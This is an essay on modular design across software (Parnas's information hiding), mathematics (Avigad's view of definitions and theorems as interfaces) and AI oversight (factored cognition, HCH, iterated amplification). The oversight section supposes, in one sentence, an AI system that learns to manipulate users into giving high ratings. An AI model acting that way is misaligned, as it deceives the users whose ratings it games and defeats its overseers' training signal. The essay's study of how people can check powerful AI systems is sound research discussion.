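# Mathematical concepts as interfaces, and whether they must come before decomposition

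## Decomposing work and thought, and what an interface does

Decomposing work means splitting it into smaller pieces that people can do separately and then put together. Programmers decompose large programs, engineers decompose machines, and mathematicians decompose long proofs. A good split often comes with a new idea, such as a definition or a standard part, that keeps the pieces from interfering with each other. If people can divide a hard problem only once someone has the right concept, can they also divide the work of finding that concept?

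The question comes up in mathematics, where the logician and philosopher Jeremy Avigad has argued that definitions and theorems serve much the same purpose as interfaces in software. It also comes up in artificial intelligence, where some researchers hope to use many small pieces of reasoning to solve hard problems and to check the work of powerful AI systems. Both discussions borrow vocabulary from software engineering and the study of complex systems.

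### Modules, interfaces and dependencies

A module is a part of a program, product or theory that someone can work on largely without looking inside the other parts. Its interface is what its users may rely on: the operations it offers and the properties it guarantees. For example, the interface of an email program's address book consists of two operations, saving an address under a name and looking up a name, and a guarantee that a look-up returns the address most recently saved under that name. The interface doesn't include where the entries are stored, so the address book's programmer can move them from the user's disk to a server without anyone else having to change their code.

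One part depends on another when a change to the second can force a change to the first. The window for writing emails depends on the address book only through the interface. If the window's programmer had taken a shortcut and read the disk file directly, the window would also depend on the file's layout, and the two programmers would have to consult each other whenever the layout changed. An interface keeps dependencies but limits them to a few stated facts. The classic advice on what to leave out of an interface is David Parnas's 1972 criterion that each module should hide a design decision likely to change.

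### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave the best-known account of why systems made of separable parts are so common. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) tells a parable of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning both of them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again from single parts. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable subassembly, ten subassemblies into a larger one, and ten of those into the watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

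Simon supposed that a watchmaker has a probability $p = 0.01$ of being interrupted while adding any one part. Tempus then finishes a watch he has begun with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 44 times in a million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but each attempt succeeds with probability $0.99^{10}$, about nine times in ten. Simon concluded that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. This estimate is rough because it counts five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts succeed and take ten. The exact expected number of parts a watchmaker handles to complete an assembly of $n$ parts is $((1-p)^{-n}-1)/p$. That comes to about 2.3 million for Tempus and about 1,170 for all of Hora's assemblies together, a ratio of roughly 2,000.

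But the parable begins after Hora has done the hard part of his work, which is finding a design with stable subassemblies. Simon does not say how Hora found it or how long that took.

The parts of real systems are seldom as separate as those of Hora's watches. Simon calls the usual case near-decomposability, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak, but not negligible, between parts. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

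The rates $r_{ij}$ at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$, per degree of difference between them, can be set out in a table with the cubicles listed room by room. The large numbers all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and every number outside the blocks is zero or very small. Simon explained that in any system with such a table, each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period depends on them only in an aggregate way. Once each room has settled to an even temperature, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building behaves. The thermometer reading serves as an interface, because someone studying the flow of heat between rooms can use it and ignore the cubicles, much as the programmer of the email window can ignore the disk file.

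Simon pointed out that very few conceivable systems have this property, although he thought it common in nature. He also left open the possibility that complex systems without such a structure exist but largely escape our understanding, because following all their interactions would exceed our memory and ability to calculate. In that case, the world would look more divisible to us than it is.

Simon extended the parable to thinking. He described the search for the proof of a difficult theorem as trial and error in a maze, where a partial result that represents recognisable progress serves as a stable subassembly. To show how much such results can shorten a search, he imagined a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A blind search takes about fifty billion billion trials on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the search takes only about 500. Without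 the clicks, a thief could not give each dial to a different accomplice, because no accomplice could tell when he had finished.

### Definitions, lemmas, theorems and proofs

Mathematicians have names for their partial results. A definition fixes the meaning of a word. For instance, a prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that no whole number except 1 and itself divides exactly. A theorem is a proved statement. A proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows from definitions, agreed starting assumptions (axioms) or statements already proved. A lemma is a proved statement whose main purpose is to help prove something else.

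Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes is a short example with all of these. The lemma is that every whole number greater than 1 is divisible by some prime. To prove it, take the number's smallest divisor greater than 1. If that divisor were not prime, it would have a smaller divisor greater than 1, which would also divide the original number, contradicting the choice of the smallest. To prove the theorem, take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides it. By the lemma, some prime does, so every finite list of primes is missing at least one.

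The proof of the theorem uses only the statement of the lemma, not its proof. One person could prove the lemma while another assumed it and proved the theorem, without either reading the other's work. The statement of the lemma is the interface between them. But somebody had to think of multiplying the primes and adding 1, and see that this lemma was the one needed, before the work could be divided.

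### Factored cognition and HCH

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, wanted to know how far people could divide thinking in general. Its project page, *Factored Cognition*, describes an attempt to solve difficult problems "by composing small and mostly context-free contributions" from individuals who do not know the big picture. It starts with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes and a computer to work out what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like. Someone new to that branch of physics cannot learn enough in that time. Now suppose this person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, each of which has its own 15 minutes, and the answers come back instantly. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, the second level has 10,000 workers and the third has a million, but each still works for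 at most 15 minutes.

The factored cognition hypothesis is the conjecture that many small and mostly independent tasks, each done with limited time and context, can add up to sophisticated reasoning and answers far beyond any single worker. A modest version of the claim is only that decomposition helps with many useful tasks. The strongest version is that enough copies of a sufficiently able worker could eventually solve any problem that any intelligence could solve. Ought treated the matter as an open question and asked which tasks, "if any", would stay out of reach.

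The idealised form of such a tree is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) whom Ought listed as a board member in 2018. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) reposts a definition that he first published in January 2016. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", and said that it had plenty of problems.

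The definition looks circular, and Richard Kennaway, a reader of the post, asked how the recursion ever stops. Vaniver, another reader, replied that if Hugh passes each question on unchanged, no copy ever does any work, but if he answers what he can and splits whatever is too complicated into simpler questions, answers can be passed back up. paulfchristiano conceded that if the chains of questions never end, a whole class of solutions fits the definition, and someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

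Vaniver's example was a mathematical conjecture. Hugh sees that he could prove it if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he sends out three questions. The copy who receives A sees that he would need Aa, Ab and Ac, and sends those on, until some copy further down can write out a proof directly. Messages travel mainly up and down the tree, so separate branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times. Any limit on message size would also restrict what the copies can tell each other. The whole process depends on Hugh being able to see, within his allotted time, which lemmas would settle a conjecture.

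It is hard to say how much a finite tree could do. A reader called cousin_it asked about a tree with ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten questions to ask. That makes about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million person-years. paulfchristiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the workers could use pointers (short labels that stand for longer texts), but added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it objected that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus and asked what the people in the tree would do all day, but nobody in the thread replied.

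### Amplification and distillation

Nobody can build HCH, because it requires an endless supply of copies of one person. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a way to train a machine towards something like it. The method, iterated amplification, alternates between amplification and distillation. During amplification, a human expert H answers a question by first asking a machine-learning agent X a fixed number of subquestions, reading each answer before asking the next. H with several copies of X is slower than X alone but should give better answers. Distillation then trains X to give the team's answers directly, and the cycle repeats with H using the improved X.

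At first X answers at random, so H does all the work and X learns only what H can answer unaided. Soon H can break slightly harder questions into ones X can already answer, and X learns those too. Training extends the tree downwards, and if all goes well the agent ends up approximating what Christiano and colleagues call "an exponentially large team of copies of H", a finite stand-in for HCH. By then, according to OpenAI's summary of the method, the system needs no human help. It also does not have to reason in the form of a tree. The tree is used only to generate answers for training, and the agent may learn to treat a problem as a whole, which the paper says can be much more efficient than solving the pieces independently.

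Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks. In one, the agent had to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points; in another, it had to find where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the same reshuffling of 64 items. The agent learned nearly as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 sample decompositions per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. But the decompositions came from a program the researchers wrote to stand in for the human. For the reshuffling task, the program split $2k$ applications into $k$ applications followed by another $k$. The agent never had to come up with that idea, and the researchers state that the experiments provide no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

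The case for such tasks rests on the assumption that a human can coordinate several copies of X so that together they do better than one. Christiano and colleagues support it by pointing to human organisations, which often outperform individuals. The improvement can be small, since ten agents that together do 10% better than one already give X something to learn from. The copies may also work one after another, so a task that nobody can speed up by adding workers may still decompose. In their worked example, they compare two designs for a public transit system by splitting the comparison into usefulness, cost and risk, and then splitting it further. Any transport planner would know those headings before starting. For harder cases, they suggest only in a parenthesis that H might delegate even the job of identifying a useful subquestion once X is sophisticated enough. Whether that works is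 close to the question of whether concepts must come before decomposition.

### Why oversight depends on decomposition

Training a system requires a way to tell how well it is doing. Christiano and colleagues point to tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, which no single person can perform or judge. Developers could instead train on an easier measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system that pursues this measure hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a different remedy for the same problem, in which two AI systems argue in short statements before a human judge.

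On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano illustrated the overseer's position with an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and wait to see what happens, or refuse and so permanently give up many things the system could have done. Decomposition would offer a third option, which is to break the argument into steps small enough for a person to check, with help on the larger steps from AI systems that people have already checked in the same way.

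Ought made the connection in its tutorial on programming with language models. The *Factored Cognition* chapter contrasts process-based systems, in which people supervise the steps of the reasoning, with outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final results. It calls factored cognition a prerequisite for making the reasoning of large language models explicit, and so easier to supervise. "Prerequisite" may be too strong, since a person can also read a model's reasoning as one continuous text. But the reader then has to follow all of it, and in the accelerator case nobody can.

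How much decomposition helps an overseer therefore depends on which steps can be split. Suppose the argument for the accelerator rests on a new physical concept. A hundred checkers could each go through one calculation that uses the concept, find no mistake, and still not know whether the concept fits the machine. If judging that takes months of study and a view of the whole design, the overseer again has to sign or refuse.

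## Information hiding as the criterion for dividing a program

Most tasks can be split in several ways, and the choice affects how much the people working on the pieces have to tell each other. David Parnas, a computer scientist, saw this in 1969, during a year's leave from his university to work for Philips in the Netherlands. In *The Secret History of Information Hiding* (2002), he recalls a lunch at which Jan, who was writing a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions), asked Johan, the database expert, what it meant to open a file, because he needed to know what code to generate. Johan drew the layout of the data on a napkin, and Jan's team filed the napkin in a binder and made copies. Months later the layout changed, and Johan forgot to update the napkin. The compiler and the database then failed to work together, and the teams took some time to find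 out why.

Parnas had warned them at lunch that they would be sorry, but he couldn't tell them what to do instead, because Jan did need some information from Johan. It took him about a year to work out that Johan should have described operations that would stay the same whatever the layout. In *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (1971), Parnas argued that telling other teams how a module works inside is actively harmful. He developed this idea into his criterion of hiding design decisions, or information hiding.

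### Two ways to divide an index program

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) tried the criterion on a small indexing program. The program reads a list of lines, such as book titles, and makes circular shifts of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end. "Theory of Games" thus also yields "of Games Theory" and "Games Theory of". The program prints all these versions of every line in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a title under any of its words.

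The first division has one module for each processing step. Input reads the lines, stores them in memory with four characters to a memory cell, and makes a table of where each line starts. Circular Shift makes a second table giving the line number and starting address of every shift. Alphabetiser makes a third table with the same entries in alphabetical order, and Output prints the index from the third table and the stored lines. A fifth module, Master Control, runs the other four in sequence. Most of the modules read tables that another module wrote, so their programmers all have to know the formats.

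The second division has six modules, and the programmers share functions instead of tables. Line Storage holds the text. Other modules call CHAR(r, w, c) to get character c of word w in line r, or WORDS(r) to get the number of words in line r. Input reads the lines and passes them to Line Storage. Circular Shifter has matching functions that behave as if it held a complete list of the shifts, although it may hold only a table of addresses, or nothing until another module calls it. Alphabetiser's function ITH(i) gives the number of the shift that comes i-th in alphabetical order. Output and Master Control do much the same jobs as before.

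Parnas then listed five decisions that someone might later want to change. The input could arrive in a different format. A large job might not fit in memory. Packing four characters to a cell saves space but slows the program, so a small job might run better with one character per cell. If the index is small, the program could store the shifts in full instead of keeping a table of addresses. Finally, it could sort gradually while printing instead of sorting everything beforehand.

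| Change | Modules affected, division by step | Modules affected, division by decision |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | Input | Input |
| Lines no longer all in memory | All five | Line Storage |
| Characters packed differently | All five | Line Storage |
| Shifts stored in full | Circular Shift, Alphabetiser, Output | Circular Shifter |
| Sorting spread over the printing | Alphabetiser, Output | Alphabetiser |

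The entries add up to 16 module revisions under the division by step and five under the division by decision. The last row shows why the totals differ. Under the division by step, Output needs a finished table when it starts, whereas under the division by decision it calls ITH(i) and works the same way whether the sorting was done earlier or happens during the call.

### The same program, but different things to know

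Both divisions work. Parnas pointed out that they could use the same algorithms and data formats and, once assembled, give identical running programs. In that case, only the people working on the program would notice a difference.

Under the division by step, the groups must design the table formats together, which is a large part of the whole job because the speed of every module depends on those formats. Under the division by decision, they mainly have to agree on function names and parameter types, so they can start working separately much earlier. Someone who wants to understand Output under the division by step must also learn something about Input, Circular Shift and Alphabetiser. Parnas thought the division by decision avoided this, though he called that his subjective judgment.

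Parnas also reported that most programmers would propose roughly the division by step. His evidence was "experiments on a small scale", for which he gave no numbers. He attributed the preference to programmers learning to begin with a flowchart, a diagram of the processing steps in order, and then turn each box into a module. Thirty years later, he wrote that he could teach the principle, warn students against flowcharts, and watch them start from one an hour later. The journal's reviewer had at first rejected the 1972 paper on the grounds that nobody divided programs the way it proposed.

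This complicates the idea that work divides easily only after someone has found the right concept. Dividing the index program by steps takes no special insight, and the pieces fit together. But the programmers have to meet to agree on table formats, and later changes spread from module to module. Programmers in one office can tolerate much of this. The copies in an HCH tree cannot hold meetings, so they would need every format specified in the questions they receive.

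Parnas tested information hiding in a software engineering course. He split a project into five modules, assigned each to a group of about four students, and had each student write the group's module by a different method. With four versions of each module, there were $4^5 = 1{,}024$ ways to assemble the program. Twenty-five randomly chosen combinations all eventually ran. The students could not rely on the details of each other's code, because they didn't know whose version theirs would have to work with.

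But Parnas had designed the interfaces himself before the students began. The experiment is evidence that people can work separately once they have good interfaces, but it provides little evidence about whether a class could have found those interfaces by dividing up the search. In his report on the experiment, Parnas (1972) called it "completely uncontrolled" and said its numerical data had "no real value", though he still considered the results a drastic improvement on existing practice.

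### Foresight, size and speed

The comparison in the table is somewhat circular. Parnas chose the five changes, and a division designed to hide certain decisions will naturally do well when those decisions change. A change that the designer didn't think of is a harder test, and the index program fails it at least once.

In the original design, every module assumes that a line is a sequence of words and a word is a sequence of characters. Sorting is therefore slow, because the program repeatedly compares words character by character. It would be much faster to sort the words once, replace each word with its position in alphabetical order, and then sort sequences of numbers. But the interfaces prevent a programmer from making this change within one module. When Parnas described the flaw in 2002, he said it had been noticed only once, although people were still using the program as a standard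 example of information hiding.

Parnas had found a smaller mistake himself by the time he published the example. The interface of Circular Shifter specified that all the shifts of the first line came before those of the second. The other modules needed only a list that contained every shift, with no shift appearing twice, and a way to look up which line a shift came from. Specifying the order ruled out a Circular Shifter that produced the shifts already in alphabetical order, which would have left Alphabetiser with nothing to do. Parnas called this a design error. His three conditions resemble a mathematical definition, in that they specify what must be true of the list and leave open how to construct it.

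The criterion therefore depends on predicting what will change. Parnas admitted that he had planned for some changes that he later learned would never happen, for fundamental reasons. People also treat some facts as permanent that later change, such as the length of a local phone number. He considered making the criterion precise with Claude Shannon's theory of information, in which a less probable message carries more information. A good interface would then contain little information, because it would include only facts that were very likely to stay true. But calculating this requires the probability of each possible change, and Parnas said that nobody ever has such data.

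The example is also very small. In the earlier version of the paper, *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1971), Parnas called the index "a poor example", because a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two and none of the usual reasons for using modules would apply. He also divided a second program there, a translator for Markov algorithms, which are lists of rules for replacing one string of characters with another. A programmer would normally begin by choosing between an interpreter, which applies the rules directly, and a compiler, which first turns them into machine code. Parnas instead made separate modules for storing the rules, applying a rule, handling the string and choosing the next rule, along with input and output. The same division worked for both kinds of translator, and only the module for applying a rule needed major changes.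 This is better evidence than the index, because the division did not depend on a choice that programmers would normally make first. But the translator is also a small program, and Parnas, who invented the criterion, divided it himself.

Hiding can also slow a program down. In the division by decision, every request for a character may be a call to another module, and each call takes time. Parnas proposed a tool that would copy a function's code into the places where other modules call it. Programmers would still see separate modules, but the running program might have no clear boundary between them. Modern compilers routinely copy short functions in this way.

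### Evidence from larger programs

Parnas and others at the US Naval Research Laboratory could not find a large product that had used information hiding consistently, so in the late 1970s they decided to build one by rewriting the flight software of the A-7E, a Navy aircraft. The existing program barely fit in memory and met its time limits, so rewriting it was a fair test of whether information hiding was practical. Parnas, Clements and Weiss described the resulting design in *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems*.

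Earlier systems built this way had between five and 20 modules, but the A-7E design needed hundreds. The laboratory found that, at that size, hiding information could make maintenance harder, because a programmer who knew nothing about the inside of most modules had to search through many documents to find the one that needed changing. Some responsibilities had also ended up in two modules and others in none. The designers therefore arranged the modules in a tree whose three top branches hid the hardware, the required behaviour of the software, and the designers' own technical decisions. They described the tree in a guide of fewer than 30 pages that every programmer had to read. So even with good interfaces, the programmers needed some shared view of the whole, which is more than Ought's factored cognition project meant to give its workers.

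Some information could not be confined to one module. For example, the details of a piece of hardware should be hidden in case the Navy replaces it, but the people who repair it need to see its fault reports. Any module that displays those reports therefore depends on the hardware too. Parnas and colleagues called their conclusions tentative because they did not yet have a running program.

*Evaluating software design processes by analyzing change data over time* (Chmura, Norcio and Wicinski, 1990) studied early changes to the design and code of the same project. Most changes took a day or less, and the majority affected at most one module. But the average effort per change rose in steps over time, and a growing share of the changes altered an interface, although the design was supposed to make such changes rare.

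The most detailed numbers come from TRALAB, a training system of about 49,000 lines of code that a contractor built for the laboratory using the A-7E method. Its designers listed the expected changes early and planned the modules around them. *Developing Software For Ease of Change* (Hager and Chmura, 1994) analysed 246 problem reports that led to changes. Of these, 29% required only new entries in a database or a training script, 53% affected one module, 15% affected two, and 3% affected three or more.

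The list of expected changes seems to have mattered a great deal. During testing, 201 of the 216 changes were of a kind the designers had expected, and 96% of those took a working day or less. The overall figures imply that at most about three of the 15 unexpected changes were that quick. But the list was broad enough to include "specifications for key data structures", so many changes would have counted as expected in any case.

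The results were weaker once people were using the system. Only 18 of the 30 changes in that period were of an expected kind, 41% affected two modules, and fewer than a quarter took a day or less. Part of the reason is that several changes added tools of several hundred lines, which would take a while under any design. One module boundary was also in the wrong place. TRALAB simulated other computer systems, and the designers had separated the behaviour of those systems from the mechanism that delivered the simulation to students. When the behaviour changed, programmers generally had to modify both modules.

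Hager and Chmura said that their data could not support any statistical argument, partly because there were so few unexpected changes. Chmura's laboratory had also developed the method he was evaluating. The contractor built TRALAB only once, so there is no version divided by processing steps to compare it with. IfSQ's summary of *An Empirical Study of Modularity on Program Modifiability* says that large programs that use information hiding are four times as easy to modify as programs that do not, but it does not explain how ease of modification was measured.

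## How mathematical definitions and theorems act as interfaces

A long proof, like a large program, can contain more detail than anyone can keep in mind at once. In *Modularity in mathematics*, Avigad (2017; published in *The Review of Symbolic Logic* in 2020) argues that mathematicians cope with this much as Parnas advised programmers to, by dividing their work into parts that hide information from one another. Avigad treats definitions, theorems and proofs as things that people design, and asks what makes a design good. Mathematicians have limited time and memory, so as well as truth they want definitions that are easy to use and proofs that don't require them to remember too much at any step. If reaching the truth were the only test, "check every natural number" would be sound advice for settling Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

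Writers on engineering and software credit modular design with five benefits, and Avigad claims all of them for mathematics. Parnas wanted three of them for his index program: comprehensibility, independent work and flexibility. The other two are reliability, because people can test the parts separately and trace a fault to one of them, and reuse, because a part that works well in one system can serve in others.

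### From programs to proofs

Avigad applies these ideas to mathematics in two steps. He first compares computer programs with formal proofs, which people write for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step against fixed logical rules. If formal proofs are a kind of code, we can describe their dependencies and interfaces as we do for programs. He then compares formal proofs with the informal ones in ordinary books and papers. If formal proofs are also good models of informal ones, we can describe ordinary mathematics in the same way.

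Mathematical definitions and theorems closely resemble code. In Lean, the proof assistant Avigad uses in his examples, every expression has a type, which determines where people can use it. The number 7 has the type of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and addition has the type of functions that take two natural numbers and return one. Lean also treats a statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A programmer defines a function by giving its name, its type and then the code that computes it, and a mathematician enters a theorem the same way, by giving its name, its statement and then its proof. An entry depends on another if it mentions the other's name, so a computer can list what a proof depends on, as it can for a program.

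Avigad also had experience of a large project run on software principles, as one of the 15 authors of the report on the formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a difficult result in algebra. A team led by Georges Gonthier finished the proof in 2012. The team built its libraries in layers, so that people working on the upper layers could ignore the constructions underneath. Preliminary theories made up almost 80% of the total length, and getting the lower layers right took more time than anything else. As with the A-7E flight software, people still had to coordinate even with good interfaces. The team members worked at several locations, needed strict naming rules and had to stop regularly to reorganise what they had written.

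The comparison between formal and informal proofs is looser, because informal proofs leave out many steps that readers have to fill in. Still, Avigad had already argued in *Mathematics and language* (2015) that formal languages are informative models of the language mathematicians normally use. He calls his two-step comparison a heuristic, and thinks mathematical knowledge would be modular even if nobody had invented proof assistants.

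*On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference* (2022), by the philosopher Brendan Larvor, replies to one of Avigad's later papers, *Reliability of mathematical inference* (2019), which is about how mathematicians can meet the standard that every correct proof should have a formal counterpart. Larvor objected that Avigad wavers between treating an informal proof as ultimately a piece of symbolic text and treating it as something more, which takes a creative act to turn into a formal proof. Larvor recommended the second view. If he is right, some of the modular structure in a formal proof may come from the person who formalised it, so formal proofs are weaker evidence about informal ones. This matters less for Avigad's main examples, which he wrote in ordinary mathematical prose.

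### What the users of a theorem rely on

The clearest case of an interface in mathematics is the statement of a theorem or lemma, as in Euclid's proof about primes. Fermat's last theorem is a more extreme example. It states that no positive whole numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Anyone who understands powers can understand the theorem, but following its proof requires mastering several fields. A mathematician who knows none of those fields can still apply it. Avigad thinks that mathematics would be unworkable if people had to go through a theorem's proof each time they used the theorem. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) draws the same parallel with programming, in which a theorem is like a function and whoever calls it depends only on its statement.

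Proof assistants enforce this kind of hiding. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, explain that once Lean has checked a proof, it keeps only the fact that the proof is valid, so nobody can refer to an object constructed inside it. Someone who needs that object elsewhere has to define it separately, outside the proof.

Mathematicians writing on paper have more freedom, and they often cite "the proof of" a lemma instead of the lemma, because the proof establishes something stronger than the statement. This is a leak, meaning that users depend on something behind the interface. If a later textbook gives a shorter proof of the lemma, that proof may not establish the stronger fact, and readers of the paper that relied on it will have to find the old proof. Stating the stronger lemma originally would avoid the problem.

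A definition's interface needs more than a type. If we know only that a function takes two natural numbers and returns another, it could be addition, multiplication or the greatest common divisor. Its users also need facts about it, which are usually theorems. Commelin and Topaz treat definitions as the main example of an abstraction boundary in mathematics.

### Two proofs about divisibility

Avigad's simplest example concerns integers, the positive and negative whole numbers and zero. By definition, $x$ divides $y$, written $x \mid y$, if there is an integer $z$ such that $y = xz$. An integer $x$ is congruent to $y$ modulo $m$, written $x \equiv y \pmod m$, if $m$ divides $x - y$. People use congruence when they care only about remainders. For example, to find the day of the week 1,000 days from now, you only need to know that $1{,}000 \equiv 6 \pmod 7$ and count forward six days.

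Avigad proves the following result twice: if $x \equiv y \pmod m$, then $x^3 + 3x + 7 \equiv y^3 + 3y + 7 \pmod m$. One way is to go back to the definitions and expand. Since $m$ divides $x - y$, there is an integer $z$ such that $x = y + mz$. Then

$$\begin{aligned} x^3 + 3x + 7 &= (y+mz)^3 + 3(y+mz) + 7 \\ &= y^3 + 3y^2mz + 3ym^2z^2 + m^3z^3 + 3y + 3mz + 7 \\ &= (y^3 + 3y + 7) + m(3y^2z + 3ymz^2 + m^2z^3 + 3z). \end{aligned}$$

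The two sides of the congruence therefore differ by a multiple of $m$. For example, take $x = 9$, $y = 2$ and $m = 7$, so that $z = 1$. The left side is $729 + 27 + 7 = 763$ and the right side is $8 + 6 + 7 = 21$. The difference is $742 = 7 \cdot 106$, which matches the last bracket in the expansion, $12 + 42 + 49 + 3 = 106$.

The other way begins with three facts about divisibility. Every integer $m$ divides 0, because $0 = m \cdot 0$. If $m$ divides $a$ and $b$, it also divides $a + b$, because if $a = mu$ and $b = mv$, then $a + b = m(u+v)$. If $m$ divides $a$, it also divides $ca$ for every integer $c$, because $ca = m(cu)$.

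These facts prove some rules for congruence modulo $m$. Every integer is congruent to itself, because $m$ divides 0. If $x \equiv y$ and $y \equiv w$, then $m$ divides both $x - y$ and $y - w$, so it divides their sum, $x - w$, and therefore $x \equiv w$. If $x \equiv y$, then $x + w \equiv y + w$, because the difference is still $x - y$. Also, $xw \equiv yw$, because the difference is $(x-y)w$. These rules let us add and multiply congruences. If $x_1 \equiv y_1$ and $x_2 \equiv y_2$, then $x_1 + x_2 \equiv y_1 + x_2 \equiv y_1 + y_2$ and $x_1x_2 \equiv y_1x_2 \equiv y_1y_2$.

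Multiplying $x \equiv y$ by itself twice gives $x^3 \equiv y^3$, multiplying it by 3 gives $3x \equiv 3y$, and adding these to $7 \equiv 7$ gives the congruence we want. In the numerical example, $729 \equiv 8$ and $27 \equiv 6 \pmod 7$. The differences are $7 \cdot 103$ and $7 \cdot 3$, and 103 and 3 add up to the 106 we found earlier, but we don't need these numbers for the proof.

The definition of divisibility hides them behind the phrase "there is", which logicians call an existential quantifier. When we write $m \mid x - y$, we claim that a suitable $z$ exists without giving its value, called a witness. In the expansion, we take $z$ out of the definition and carry it through every line, which Avigad describes as breaking an abstraction barrier. In the proof from rules, witnesses appear only where we prove the facts about divisibility. The rules for congruence use only those facts, and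 the final calculation uses only the rules. We can still find the witness by dividing $x - y$ by $m$, but for this theorem it matters only that the answer is an integer.

If we replace $x^3$ with $x^{30}$, the expansion of $(y+mz)^{30}$ has 31 terms, while the proof from rules only needs more multiplications of the same kind. We can use the rules to prove the result for every polynomial with integer coefficients. Avigad acknowledges that the proof from rules is no shorter than the expansion if we count the auxiliary facts, but other proofs can use those facts too.

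The proof from rules also passes the kind of test Parnas set for his index program. Suppose someone defines $x \equiv y \pmod m$, for positive $m$, to mean that $x$ and $y$ leave the same remainder when divided by $m$. They must prove the rules again but can keep the final calculation word for word.

However, people could divide the work without any of this. Every term in the expansion of $(y+mz)^{30}$ except $y^{30}$ contains a factor $m$, so 30 people could check one term each. The person combining their answers would need to know only that a sum of multiples of $m$ is a multiple of $m$, which does not require a conceptual breakthrough. But they would not end up with rules to use on the next problem.

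### Euler's proof and the group axioms

Fermat's little theorem is the statement that if $p$ is a prime that does not divide $a$, then $a^{p-1} \equiv 1 \pmod p$. For example, $2^6 = 64$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Avigad compares the proof that Leonhard Euler published in 1761 with a modern one.

Euler had already shown that some positive power of $a$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by $p$. If $a^\lambda$ is the lowest such power, then $1, a, a^2, \ldots, a^{\lambda-1}$ leave $\lambda$ different remainders, none of them zero. With $a = 2$ and $p = 7$, $\lambda$ is 3 and the remainders are 1, 2 and 4. If some nonzero remainder $k$ is missing, Euler multiplies each of the $\lambda$ powers by $k$ and shows that the products leave $\lambda$ new remainders. With $k = 3$, they are 3, 6 and 5.

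To show that they are new, he supposes that $a^\mu k$ leaves the same remainder as some power $a^\alpha$. We can take $\alpha$ to be at least $\mu$, because adding $\lambda$ to the exponent doesn't change the remainder. Then $p$ divides $a^\alpha - a^\mu k$, which equals $a^\mu(a^{\alpha-\mu} - k)$. Since $p$ is prime and does not divide $a^\mu$, it must divide $a^{\alpha-\mu} - k$. But then $k$ is the remainder of a power of $a$, contrary to the assumption. A similar calculation shows that the new remainders all differ from one another. This first step takes 32 lines in the English translation that Avigad quotes, and the whole proof runs to line 127.

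The modern proof uses the concept of a group. A group is a set with a multiplication that satisfies three axioms: $(ab)c = a(bc)$ for all elements; there is an element 1 such that $1a = a1 = a$; and every element $a$ has an inverse $a^{-1}$, which gives 1 when multiplied by $a$ on either side. The nonzero remainders modulo $p$ form a group $G$ if we multiply them and take the remainder. The powers of $a$ form a subgroup $H$, which is a group inside $G$. For any $k$ in $G$, the coset $Hk$ is the set of all products $hk$ with $h$ in $H$. In the example, $H$ is $\{1, 2, 4\}$ and $H3$ is $\{3, 6, 5\}$.

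If $k$ is not in the coset $Hr$, then $Hk$ and $Hr$ have no element in common, because if $h_1k = h_2r$, multiplying by $h_1^{-1}$ on the left gives $k = h_1^{-1}h_2r$, which is in $Hr$. Every coset also has as many elements as $H$, because if $h_1k = h_2k$, multiplying by $k^{-1}$ on the right gives $h_1 = h_2$. We can therefore fill up $G$ with separate cosets of equal size, starting with $H$ and each time choosing an element outside the cosets we already have. If this takes $n$ cosets, $G$ has $n$ times as many elements as $H$. In our case, $p - 1 = \lambda n$, so $a^{p-1} = (a^\lambda)^n \equiv 1^n = 1 \pmod p$.

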